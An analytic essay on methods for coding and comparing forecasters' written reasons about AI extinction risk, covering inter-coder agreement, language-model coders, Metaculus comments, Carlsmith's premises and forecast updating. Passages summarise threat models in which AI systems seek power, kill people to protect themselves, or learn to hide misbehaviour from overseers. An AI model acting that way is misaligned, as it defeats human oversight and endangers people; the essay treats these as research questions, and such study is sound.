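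The coders should measure their agreement before they settle their disputes, because afterwards they will agree almost perfectly, however bad the rule is. They can then settle the disputes by talking them through or asking a third person, and count the codes.

### Cohen's kappa

Two people who label passages at random will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

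Here p_o is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the category. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose two coders look for "killing everyone is physically hard" in 100 passages:

| | Coder B marks it | Coder B doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A marks it | 20 | 10 | 30 |
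| Coder A doesn't | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 85 of the 100 passages (both marked 20 and neither marked 65), so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.85. If their choices were unrelated, both would mark a passage 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the time, and neither would mark it 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the time. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.60, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. By a common rule of thumb, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", though the cut-offs are arbitrary. With only 100 passages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.80.

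The argument appears in 20% of passages if the coders reject all 15 disputed ones and in 35% if they accept them all. Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range like this when texts stay ambiguous even under a good rule.

When a category is rare, kappa can be low even if coders agree on almost every passage, and a single label can change it a lot. For example, two coders might check 100 passages for the argument that we live in a simulation. If both mark one passage, each marks two more that the other doesn't, and neither marks the remaining 95, they agree on 96% of passages, but kappa is only 0.31. If one coder also marked one of the passages that only the other had marked, kappa would rise to 0.56. Nakamura and colleagues had this problem with Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle more than two coders. On four of their tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were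 positive, and alpha was below 0.45 although the coders agreed on more than 85% of labels. It is therefore best to report percent agreement alongside kappa or alpha, separately for each category.

### Errors that coders can share

A high kappa doesn't show that the coders are right. In the study by Liu and colleagues, three people and five language models labelled teachers' messages using 72 categories. An education researcher then compared 855 pairs of labellings without knowing who or what had produced them. The human coders agreed about as well on a category for reading and writing skills as they did overall. Where people and models disagreed about this category, the researcher endorsed 30% of the human uses and 61% of the models'. Another expert might have sided with the coders, but the result shows how trained people could share a habit of using a category too narrowly.

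Several passages in the XPT texts could lead two coders to agree on the wrong code. For example, team 343 put a planet-cooling scenario, which is a reason for worry, under a heading for reasons for reassurance. Two coders who trusted the heading would both count it as reassurance. Coders should judge the direction from the passage itself and record the heading separately.

Writers also report arguments they don't accept. Hadshar cites team 343's passages on new pathogens and purpose-built proteins to support the argument that an AI would have many ways to cause a catastrophe, although the team mostly objected to both ideas. A coder could add a label for whether the writer supports an argument, rejects it or only reports it. The label is especially useful for team rationales, because FRI asked the teams to describe both sides.

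Some passages fit more than one category. Hadshar puts the passage from team 341 under three headings and a shorter one from team 339, also about self-improvement, under two. Making coders choose a single label would cause needless disagreements. If they can choose several, their choices can be compared using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of labels both coders used divided by the number that at least one of them used. If one coder chooses "means" and "incentives" and the other only "means", the similarity is 1/2. Liu and colleagues preferred this measure because their coders used only about two of the 72 labels per message, so a measure that counted the unused labels as agreement would have given very high scores.

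Counts also favour people who write a lot. In FRI's later survey of AI forecasts, 23% of superforecasters' rationales were longer than 200 words, against 8% of experts' (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). A count of every mention would therefore make superforecasters' arguments look more popular than they are. Counting each argument once per rationale only partly fixes this. If every sentence has a 10% chance of mentioning an argument, the argument will appear in 41% of five-sentence rationales and 79% of fifteen-sentence ones, so a fair comparison needs rationales of similar length.

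### Mentions and weight

Even a perfect count of mentions wouldn't show how much each argument affected the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster starts at 8%, halves that because AGI may arrive late, and then divides by ten because killing everyone is hard, ending at 0.4%. A coder would record one mention of each argument, though the second reduced the forecast by a much larger factor.

How often people mention an argument depends partly on whom they are writing for. A team may spend pages on a minor point because two members disagree about it, and never write down an assumption they all share. Some people repeat an argument because it is easy to explain.

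Counting arguments can show which ones people knew about and whether one group mentioned them more often than another, but it is less suited to measuring how much each one affected a forecast. The difficulty of killing everyone, for example, is the most common argument in Hadshar's notes, yet it can't explain most of the gap between superforecasters and experts. To measure an argument's effect, researchers need a second forecast from the same person that assumes the argument is wrong. FRI collected something close to this for timing when it asked participants to assume AGI by 2070.

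### A dataset of annotated rationales

*FORECAST2023* (Górska, Lawrence and Reed, 2024), a University of Dundee paper presented at the LREC-COLING conference on language resources, provides a set of forecasting rationales with figures for agreement between coders. The texts come from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a project funded by a US intelligence research agency, in which 537 people forecast geopolitical events and wrote about 75,000 rationales. The researchers dropped rationales under ten words and picked 120 forecasts at random, limiting how many could come from one person or question. Including later updates, the sample has 205 rationales on 100 questions.

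The coding scheme, Inference Anchoring Theory, records the structure of an argument rather than its topic. An analyst cuts the text into the smallest pieces that play a part in the argument and rewrites each as a statement that makes sense on its own. The analyst then maps which statements support, contradict or restate one another, and labels what the writer is doing, such as asserting something or only raising it as a possibility.

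One forecaster, for example, gave Emmanuel Macron a 5% chance of a serious leadership disruption in 2019. The analyst coded a comment about the strength of the yellow-vest protests as conflicting with this forecast, and the claim that the protests would not force Macron out as supporting it.

Of the links within the rationales and between rationales and forecasts, 61% mark support, 34% restatement and 5% conflict, so these forecasters seldom argued against themselves. The whole dataset has almost as many conflicts as supports, mostly because software added 872 of the 946 conflicts automatically. It did so because the possible answers to each question contradict one another.

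Eleven trained analysts did the manual work, and a second analyst reviewed each map. To measure agreement, Górska and colleagues had different analysts redo 15 of the 120 maps. The score was 0.78 on a measure that combines kappa for the links and labels with agreement on where to cut the text. This is a good result for such a detailed scheme, but it probably overstates how well analysts working alone would agree, since a colleague had reviewed both versions of each map before the comparison. The dataset has only 74 conflicts inside its rationales, so 15 maps would contain about nine, too few to show whether analysts can reliably identify counterarguments. The analysts also saw the forecasts, because the scheme requires them to link reasons to probabilities.

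The scheme would help with the XPT's problem of teams reporting arguments they didn't accept. Coders would still need topic categories, because a map shows that one statement supports another but not whether either is about timing or regulation.

### When a language model does the coding

People would need months to code the XPT's five million words, so a language model is an obvious alternative. FRI already uses models alongside human judges to choose the best rationales in its survey of AI forecasts. Murphy and colleagues explain that FRI keeps the scoring criteria secret so that participants can't tailor their rationales to them. This also means that outsiders can't check the scores.

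Models usually give similar results when an analysis is repeated. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026) reports a correlation above 0.95 between the original results and those from a repeat three months later with the same models. Liu and colleagues ran four models twice, and the kappa between each model's two runs was at least 0.87. But consistent results may still be wrong, because a model may misapply a category in the same way every time.

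A second model isn't quite the same as a second independent coder. The five models in that study agreed with one another more than with people, and when all five chose a label, human coders had chosen it only 63% of the time. Models can also differ more than this suggests. In Karvetski, Huang and colleagues' 2026 study *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, two models agreed at a kappa of only 0.59.

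A model's low agreement with human coders may be due to the task. On the seven tasks where Nakamura and colleagues agreed more with one another, their average alpha was 0.61, and 12 of their 13 models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, the human average was 0.28 and the same 12 models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also disagreed with one another roughly three times as much on texts that the human coders had disagreed about. Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, found that model coding met their proposed reliability standard on data from three published articles.

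A check on XPT rationales could combine the methods of Nakamura's and Liu's teams:

1. Two people code a random sample of passages and calculate kappa for each category.
2. Several models code the same passages by the same rule, also without the forecasts.
3. The researchers compare each model's agreement with the people to the people's agreement with each other, and drop any model that does much worse.
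4. The remaining models code everything else, and people read the passages on which they disagree.
5. An expert judges a sample of disputes without knowing which labels came from people.

The researchers should choose the models and the instructions before looking at any results. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large Language Model Hacking* that these choices can change the labels and so bias later analysis. With the XPT, a recent model may also have seen Hadshar's post in training, because the post has been online since 2023 with its quotations already sorted. Rationales that have never been public would make a fairer test.

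The researchers also need to know whether a model applies a label too often or too rarely. In the study of teachers' messages, GPT-4o left 41% of the messages unlabelled, compared with 2% for people. Suppose a model finds an argument in 300 of 1,000 passages, 80% of these labels are right, and 10% of the other 700 passages also contain the argument. The true number is 240 + 70 = 310, so the model's total is almost correct despite 130 wrong labels. But if most of the missed passages came from experts, a comparison between experts and superforecasters would be badly wrong.

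## Reading Metaculus comments and premise-by-premise reviews

The XPT's team rationales list arguments without showing how much each one changed a forecast. Comments on Metaculus are even harder to connect to probabilities, because most people who forecast extinction there never explain their forecasts. Superforecasters who reviewed a report on AI risk in 2023 gave a separate probability for each step of its argument, which shows exactly where they disagreed with it.

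### How comments relate to forecasts

A user only has to move a slider to forecast on Metaculus. In its *FAQ*, Metaculus invites comments on every question and asks that they do more than state an opinion, except for "quantified predictions". A comment can therefore be just a number, or a long argument that doesn't make the writer's forecast clear. A stated number also goes out of date if the writer later moves the slider.

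The Community Prediction, the headline figure on a question page, is the median of users' latest forecasts, with recent ones counting for more. Comments can affect it only by persuading readers to change their forecasts. By default, a forecast lapses after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the user renews it. For a question that runs from 2017 to 2100, that is about eight years. The comments stay, so the page may gradually fill with reasons for forecasts that no longer count.

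Readers can upvote a comment or vote that it changed their mind. They can also rate "key factors", short statements of things that make the event more or less likely. Metaculus combines these votes to choose six top comments each week, weighting upvotes and changed minds at 40% each and key factors at 20%. It ignores votes cast more than seven days after a comment appeared. The changed-mind votes are the most useful for judging a comment's influence, though a total doesn't show which way readers moved or how far. Attention from other forecasters is a poor guide to accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues found that, in an older tournament, the rationales that others had rated were much longer than usual but came with forecasts of nearly the same accuracy.

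*Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) identifies common themes in the comments on Metaculus questions about mpox, relying on the author's knowledge of the field instead of a formal analysis. This approach can produce good hypotheses about why people forecast as they did, but another reader might have chosen different themes.

### The extinction and catastrophe questions

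*Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, a question by the Metaculus user jzima (2017), had a median forecast of 1% in November 2025. About 1,700 people had answered it, and the page had 374 comments. At most 22% of the forecasters had written anything, and the share must be lower because some people comment more than once. Newer questions have even less text. For example, lbiii's question about AI reducing humanity below 5,000 people had nine comments and 76 forecasters.

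The only key factor on jzima's page, "Possibility of AI smarter than humans, with goal of wiping out humans", was also the best-supported reason there, with 26 votes. It is a reason for a higher forecast. Nobody had added a factor explaining why extinction is unlikely, although that is the main thing to explain about a median of 1%. The factor's wording is also narrower than the worries in the XPT texts, where AIs mostly kill people to protect themselves or as a side effect of something else.

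One commenter on the question advised everyone to enter the lowest possible probability, whatever the actual risk, because forecasters will collect points if humanity survives and nobody will care about the score if it doesn't. The commenter called this "pseudo humorous". A forecaster who posts as Linch quoted it in a discussion of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and suspected that some users took such advice seriously. Another reader estimated the probability that the points would matter at about one in 10,000, assuming a 6% chance that Metaculus exists in 2100, a 1% chance that the user is alive and a 15% chance that the user still cares. Odds that low make cheating pointless, but they also remove the reward for accuracy.

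Comments sometimes seem to change forecasts. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* quotes Linch, who wrote that one of their comments had "arguably changed the community's estimates by ~10%". This is Linch's own guess, and the estimates might have moved anyway.

A Metaculus forecast can change a lot with few comments to explain it. One question in Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* is whether AI will be the cause if a global catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity. When 368 people had answered, the median was 35% and there were 40 comments. By June 2026, the median had fallen to 25%, with 468 forecasters and 45 comments. The five new comments could have been very persuasive, but it seems more likely that newcomers gave lower forecasts or that earlier forecasters lowered theirs without commenting.

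Medians can also hide the people whose reasons would be most interesting. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, by the user will_aldred (2024), had a median of 1% when 70 people had answered, but Metaculus gave the mean as 13.2%. If half of them answered 1% or less, the other half, whose worry the median doesn't show, must have averaged at least 25%.

By October 2025 the median on will_aldred's question had risen to 2%, with 142 forecasters and 11 comments. This is hard to reconcile with the 1% for extinction from any cause before 2100, since a person could hold both views only by giving AGI at most about a 50% chance of arriving by 2095. But different people answered the two questions, so no one person need hold both views. Combining forecasts raises the same problem. In autumn 2025, Metaculus users put a 33% chance on the population falling by a tenth within five years at some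 point before 2100. They gave a 27% chance that AI would be the cause if such a catastrophe happened and, on another question, a 26% chance that if AI did cause one, it would kill at least 95% of people. The product is about 2.3%, which may not match any single user's opinion, and nobody wrote a comment to defend it.

### Reasons written by bots

By default, Metaculus excludes bots from the Community Prediction, so their reasoning can affect it only through human readers. The bots' explanations are still worth reading because bots now forecast very well. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models were about level with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark.

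Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) quotes a typical explanation from a group of AI agents, which spent five minutes on the question and gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The agents described a "tough conjunctive chain of requirements", meaning that several things had to go right. They cited the existence of more than 200 cold viruses, 50 years of failed vaccine research, and a developer's schedule that left little time for trials and approval. A reader can look these facts up but can't check whether they lead to 7% or 2%, because the explanation doesn't give probabilities for the points about biology and scheduling.

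Bots can also forecast the same question repeatedly without remembering their earlier answers, which people can't do. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) had a small OpenAI model forecast 15 Metaculus events about 30 times each. In each run, the model searched the web afresh and then estimated the probability from three different framings. The prompt stayed the same, so the runs on an event differed only because of chance in the model's sampling and search results. Researchers can therefore see which reasons accompany higher or lower forecasts from the same forecaster, whereas a person usually gives them only one rationale and one forecast. However, all the forecasts came from one model, and another might reason quite differently.

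### Six premises about power-seeking AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first made public in 2021), Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the case for AI risk into six premises and gave each a probability. The paper is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as research or hacking, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power. Carlsmith calls such a system misaligned if it would seek power in ways its designers didn't intend. The premises concern events before 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

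Good Judgment Inc. later asked superforecasters to do the same exercise. These are their medians from May 2023:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
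| 4. Misaligned systems seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities he gives his six premises to get an overall estimate of about 5.1% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). In May 2022 he added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%.

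The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher joint probability than Carlsmith did, 42% compared with 21%. They gave the last three 0.5%, compared with Carlsmith's 25%, so their lower overall estimate comes entirely from the premises about what happens after people have started building dangerous systems. Similarly, in the XPT's follow-up survey, doubts about the arrival of AGI explained little of the superforecasters' low forecasts.

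The fifth premise matters most. If the superforecasters had accepted Carlsmith's 40% for it and kept their other answers, their product would have risen from 0.2% to 1.7%. Accepting Carlsmith's figure for either the fourth or the sixth would have raised it only to about 0.5%.

The sixth premise is largely a question of ethics. Someone might expect the AIs that take over to be conscious and happy, or to have reasonably good values, and so deny that the loss of human control would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith points out that the argument concerns a loss of power that people didn't choose, and that deliberately sharing power with AIs might turn out to be right. Skill at forecasting elections doesn't obviously help with these questions. Without the sixth premise, the product is 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters, which cuts the difference between them from a factor of 25 to a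 factor of ten.

### Reasons attached to the premises

According to *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, 21 superforecasters reviewed the report. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the project. The reviewers first made their forecasts alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. Everyone had a last chance to update their forecasts in May 2023. As in the XPT, a written review may therefore explain a forecast that its author later changed.

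Much of the disagreement over premises 4 and 5 is about what Carlsmith calls correction, which means noticing that an AI is seeking power and stopping it. Weaker systems will probably misbehave first, and these "warning shots" should alert people while the problem is still manageable. Carlsmith doubts that this will be enough, for three reasons:

- People can recognise a problem without knowing how to solve it. Training that punishes lying, for instance, might only teach a system to avoid lies that people would detect.
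- More capable systems are better at predicting what people will catch, so visible misbehaviour could become rarer even if alignment hasn't improved.
- Some developers may carry on regardless, because they think the risk is small or want the profits, and competition may then push more cautious developers to follow.

Carlsmith compares this with climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and broadly agreed about the problem in the 1980s, yet emissions continued.

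Before the superforecasters took part, Open Philanthropy asked a dozen other people, mostly philosophers and AI researchers, to review the report using nearly the same survey. Their estimates depended partly on whether they expected problems to be corrected. An anonymous software engineer gave premise 4 only 10%, citing warning shots and the responses to them, and rejected the climate comparison because far more people can emit carbon than can build advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave premise 5 only 20% because he expected competing powers, better cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AIs to keep a misaligned system in check. Daniel Kokotajlo gave premise 5 95% because he had little faith in civilisation's response and saw many ways useful warning shots might never come.

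Assigning a probability to each premise also reveals disagreements that a single forecast on Metaculus would hide. The philosopher David Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the total risk at 2%. Wallace gave advanced AI only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070, but thought that if it came and was hard to align, serious damage was 95% likely. The engineer's estimates were almost the reverse, at 90% for feasibility and 10% for serious damage. News that such systems had become feasible should therefore make Wallace far more worried but hardly affect the engineer.

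Carlsmith sometimes used the reviews to correct problems that nobody could have spotted from the numbers alone. Good Judgment's data listed one superforecaster's answer to several questions as ".01%", but after reading the review, Carlsmith concluded that the entries should be "No answer" or figures such as "Less than .5%". Another superforecaster had given two sets of forecasts based on two meanings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged the two sets.

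Carlsmith wrote afterwards that the superforecasters' arguments had not changed his mind much, though their lower forecasts had made him somewhat less confident. He suspected that they disagreed mostly about how much weight to give familiar considerations, and that good forecasters might have their greatest advantage in this kind of judgement. If so, a premise-by-premise review shows where the weights differ, but it may not explain why a superforecaster gave a premise 5% rather than 40%.

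### Do chains of premises give answers that are too low?

Nate Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls 5% much too low. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the risk above 77%. One of Soares's objections was that splitting an argument into many steps tends to produce a low probability regardless of the evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, had named this problem the "multiple stage fallacy".

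The probability that six premises are all true equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The multiplication is valid, but the probabilities people supply can be wrong. Many feel overconfident when they write 95%. If six premises should each get 95%, the product is 74%, but a forecaster who never goes above 85% will get at most 38%.

People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is bad at handling AI. If it is bad, serious damage is 90% likely, and permanent loss of control is 90% likely given serious damage. If it is good, each figure is 10%. A forecaster who gives each step a 50% chance will multiply them and get 25%. The right answer is (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1), or 41%, because serious damage would be strong evidence that the world is bad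 at handling AI.

Soares also thought that Carlsmith had the chain the wrong way round. As *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* summarises the dispute, Carlsmith treats catastrophe as needing all six conditions, whereas Soares thinks that any one of several failures would be enough, so survival needs a long list of things to go right. The same reluctance to give high probabilities that lowered the risk estimate in Carlsmith's chain raises it in Soares's. If survival needs six successes and each deserves 95%, the risk is 26%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each 85% will put it at 62%.

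Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report and put the risk at 30%, made a related complaint. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask how likely it is that some particular AI will disempower humanity. Lifland thought they should ask how likely the world is to reach a stable state in which nobody deploys such an AI, as a board-game player thinks about which positions lead to a win. Asking this makes it harder to forget that there may be many developers, any of whom could cause a disaster. Carlsmith agreed that such a state was important but replied that a broader focus on good outcomes would bring in too many other subjects, such as human misuse of AI.

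Carlsmith anticipates much of this criticism in his report. He concedes that the premises leave out some routes to catastrophe, which makes the product a lower bound, and an appendix restates the argument with fewer premises and in terms of survival. He also replies that using few premises, or estimating the total directly, can hide how many things have to happen. Someone who feels that AI risk is 30% may not have noticed that their scenario requires six separate events. Some outcomes do have many requirements, and a possible bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

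The superforecasters' direct median of 1% is five times the product of their medians for the premises, but this may not support Soares, because part or all of the gap could come from the way medians work. Among the nine earlier reviewers who gave a number for every premise and for the total, the product of the medians is 9.6%, well above the median total of 3.5%, even though eight of the nine gave totals that roughly matched the product of their own answers. A fair test therefore has to compare the two figures within each person. Kokotajlo's premises, for example, multiply to 44%, against a total of 65%, though routes outside the six premises might account for some of the difference. Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters whether their own two figures differed, and in which direction.

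### The longitudinal panel

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly asks the same people for forecasts about AI and their reasons. Its members include more than 330 computer scientists, AI industry experts, economists and policy specialists, and 60 superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of their rationales to find out what people who expect fast progress think will cause it, and what others think will slow it down. Most of the questions are about AI's capabilities and economic effects, so the rationales add more to the XPT's arguments about timing than to those about whether an AI could kill everyone.

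Across all the questions, about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A rationale should explain both. An expert who thinks progress could easily be fast or slow has to give reasons for each possibility, and a coder who records only the main argument will make that expert look more certain than the forecast does.

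Some panel questions let readers test the reasons behind a forecast as well as the number. In the 2025 results, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. If AI solved one, that wouldn't prove that a forecast of 20% was bad, since the expert might just have been unlucky. But if the expert's reason was that language models can't sustain a long proof, the solution would show that this reason was wrong. One panel member explains his forecast on this question in FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, so readers can test his reasons in the same way.

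The panel also turns some of the XPT's vaguer arguments into forecasting questions. Several XPT teams wrote that AI might speed up AI research and so improve explosively. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes the fourth round, in which FRI designed questions around this mechanism, asking how AI would affect AI research and the companies that do it. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the eighth round was the first to repeat a question from round one. Repeated questions let researchers compare what the same person wrote before and after a year of progress.

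Asking for reasons can also help catch badly worded questions. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal argued that many panellists had probably misunderstood one long, complicated question, which mixed up their beliefs about AI progress with their beliefs about the panel's accuracy. FRI corrected its description of the question but said the main findings still held. The panellists' rationales could help settle whether they misunderstood it, since people who misread a question often reveal it when they explain their answer.

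## Testing whether rationales predicted updating

When the same person forecasts a question twice, researchers can test whether the first rationale predicted the change in the forecast. Whether reading other people's rationales causes people to change their forecasts is a separate question. If one rationale moved every reader by the same amount, reading it would have caused the updates, but the readers' own earlier rationales could not predict who would update more. If people who admitted knowing little about AI moved towards the middle whatever they read, their own rationales would predict a change that reading hadn't caused.

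### The data each test needs

To test whether a rationale predicted how someone's forecast changed, a researcher needs that person's own rationale and their earlier and later forecasts. The XPT's team rationales can't be used for this because they combine several people's reasons. Coders would need to use the individual rationales from the first stage, without seeing the later forecasts.

A test would also have to account for each person's starting forecast. A forecaster at 40% has more room to fall than one at 0.1%, and extreme first answers tend to move back towards the middle, partly because some of them were careless. If people who write about self-improving AI start high and later come down, the argument may have had nothing to do with the change. The text is informative only if adding it to the starting forecast predicts updates more accurately than the starting forecast alone.

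To find out whether reading others' forecasts or rationales causes people to update, researchers have to randomly assign what each forecaster reads. A good experiment would have at least three groups: one that only gets a second chance to answer, one that sees others' forecasts, and one that sees the forecasts with their rationales. Comparing the last two groups shows what the rationales add. The XPT had no such groups, and its participants saw forecasts and rationales together while also reading the news.

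Reading forecasters' reasons can even make people update less on their forecasts. In the Astral Codex Ten post on the tournament, Scott Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to 20–25% out of respect for the forecasters' record. He didn't go lower mainly because the arguments, as one participant described them, seemed poor. He might have updated further if he had seen only the median forecast.

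### Measuring an update

Percentage points are a poor measure of changes in small probabilities. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles a risk but is only one point, the same as a rise from 30% to 31%, which barely alters it. The first change is larger in log odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. An update is the final log odds minus the initial log odds, so a move from 1% to 2% is an update of −3.892 − (−4.595), or about 0.70.

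| Change in forecast | Percentage points | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 0.70 |
| 30% to 31% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10% to 50% | 40 | 2.20 |
| 0.0001% to 0.001% | 0.0009 | 2.30 |

Log odds also match how evidence should change a forecast. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it is not adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to a person's log odds, whatever their starting forecast. Two people who respond equally to the same evidence therefore move equally in log odds, though they may move by very different amounts in percentage points.

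The last row of the table shows why log odds aren't enough on their own, and it makes sense to report changes in percentage points too. A forecaster who moves from one in a million to one in 100,000 registers a larger update in log odds than one who moves from 10% to 50%, even though people probably can't tell the first two probabilities apart. A forecast of exactly 0% has no log odds, so researchers must drop it or replace it with a tiny number, and their choice can change the average. Percentage points are also closer to what a policymaker needs when weighing the cost of a precaution.

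### How far the medians moved

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger gave the median forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 from the private first stage and from the end of the tournament:

| Group | First stage | Final | Change in points | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% | −3 | −0.72 |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% | −0.12 | −0.28 |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians fell by about half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but by only 18% in log odds, from 2.54 to 2.09. The experts' median was 12 times the superforecasters' at the start and eight times at the end. Karger rounded both ratios to ten and said that anyone who cares only about ratios won't see much convergence.

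Both medians fell. The experts moved towards the superforecasters, and the superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts. If the experts' case for worry had any effect on the superforecasters, it doesn't show in the median.

Much of this pattern could arise without any persuasion. Suppose both groups read a piece of good news that is half as likely to appear if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. The experts would go from 6% to 3.1% and the superforecasters from 0.5% to 0.25%. The gap would shrink from 5.5 percentage points to 2.8 even though neither group learned anything from the other, and in log odds it wouldn't shrink at all. Karger mentions news as a possible cause, since people were paying more attention to AI safety at the time.

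The experts' forecasts fell more than the superforecasters' even in log odds, so persuasion may have played some part. Karger said the convergence was statistically significant if one treats the forecasts as independent, but forecasts from teammates who have argued for months aren't independent. About half of the experts dropped out, which makes the change even harder to interpret. If FRI excluded them from the final median, the median may have fallen because worried experts quit. If FRI kept their old forecasts, some of the apparent refusal to update came from experts who had left.

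*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) also reported some convergence on extinction caused by AI by 2050 and on extinction from any cause, but very little on the short-run questions and some of the other long-run risks. It described the whole tournament as showing "minimal convergence of beliefs". The Forecasting Research Institute added in its announcement that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

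A median can understate how much individual forecasters moved as well as overstate it. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes two ways a group can converge that produce the same final spread of opinions. In one, everyone shifts towards the average by the same proportion and keeps their rank. In the other, some sceptics become supporters and some supporters become sceptics. Likewise, if ten superforecasters had gone from 0.1% to 5% and ten others from 5% to 0.1%, the XPT's median would not have changed. FRI's remark that few minds changed suggests that such swaps were rare, but measuring how rare would require the individual forecasts.

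### The confirmation account

In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues find the lack of movement in forecasts puzzling, because participants had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments. Ideal reasoners weighing the same weak evidence about the future should have influenced one another more.

The article's explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they don't expect a result that could embarrass them. Forecasters will soon hear about a bad miss on a 2024 question, but almost certainly not about one on a 2100 question. Before the results were in, Karger and colleagues had already listed slow feedback on accuracy in their 2022 design paper as one reason ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk.

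Two findings support the explanation. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Both findings are consistent with a biased search for evidence, but both could also arise without one. Someone who expects AI to improve exponentially should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Karger made nearly the same point in the interview, saying that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its start. People whose colleagues worry about AI may overestimate how much everyone else worries, even if they read the arguments fairly. To test directly for a biased search, researchers would have to record which arguments people read and which they skipped.

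Both findings also concern the worried side. The superforecasters stayed put too, and they had no feedback coming on 2100 either.

Forecasts converged most clearly on the questions about extinction by 2050 and 2100. This suggests that missing feedback wasn't the main obstacle to persuasion, because if it were, people should have persuaded one another more on questions that resolved soon. But the evidence isn't decisive, since people who disagreed about AI risk gave surprisingly similar short-run forecasts and so had less room to converge.

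### Rival explanations

Perhaps participants didn't engage with one another enough. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whom Alexander quotes at length, thought that 59 questions had spread the debate too thinly. FRI asked participants to work on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to do more. McCluskey would have preferred to concentrate on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would pass human level. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

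Another participant made the same complaint from the opposite side in a comment on Astral Codex Ten, saying that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and that the tournament's platform wasn't built for discussing particular disagreements in depth. A third, replying to FRI's announcement, wondered whether strong team identities had made people less willing to change their minds. Superforecasters and experts had spent the second stage in separate teams.

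FRI's observation about the most active participants is only weak evidence against the idea that low engagement explains the lack of convergence, because the people who argue most may be those with the firmest views. FRI's 2023 follow-up is better evidence. In it, 22 people each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk and still hardly converged, so I doubt another month of comment threads would have done much better.

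Different starting assumptions explain more of the disagreement. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) cite the economist Robert Aumann's theorem that two rational people with the same prior beliefs can't keep disagreeing once their current probabilities are common knowledge between them. XPT participants could see their teammates' forecasts, so those who kept disagreeing must have had different priors, fallen short of ideal rationality, or doubted that the others were reasoning well.

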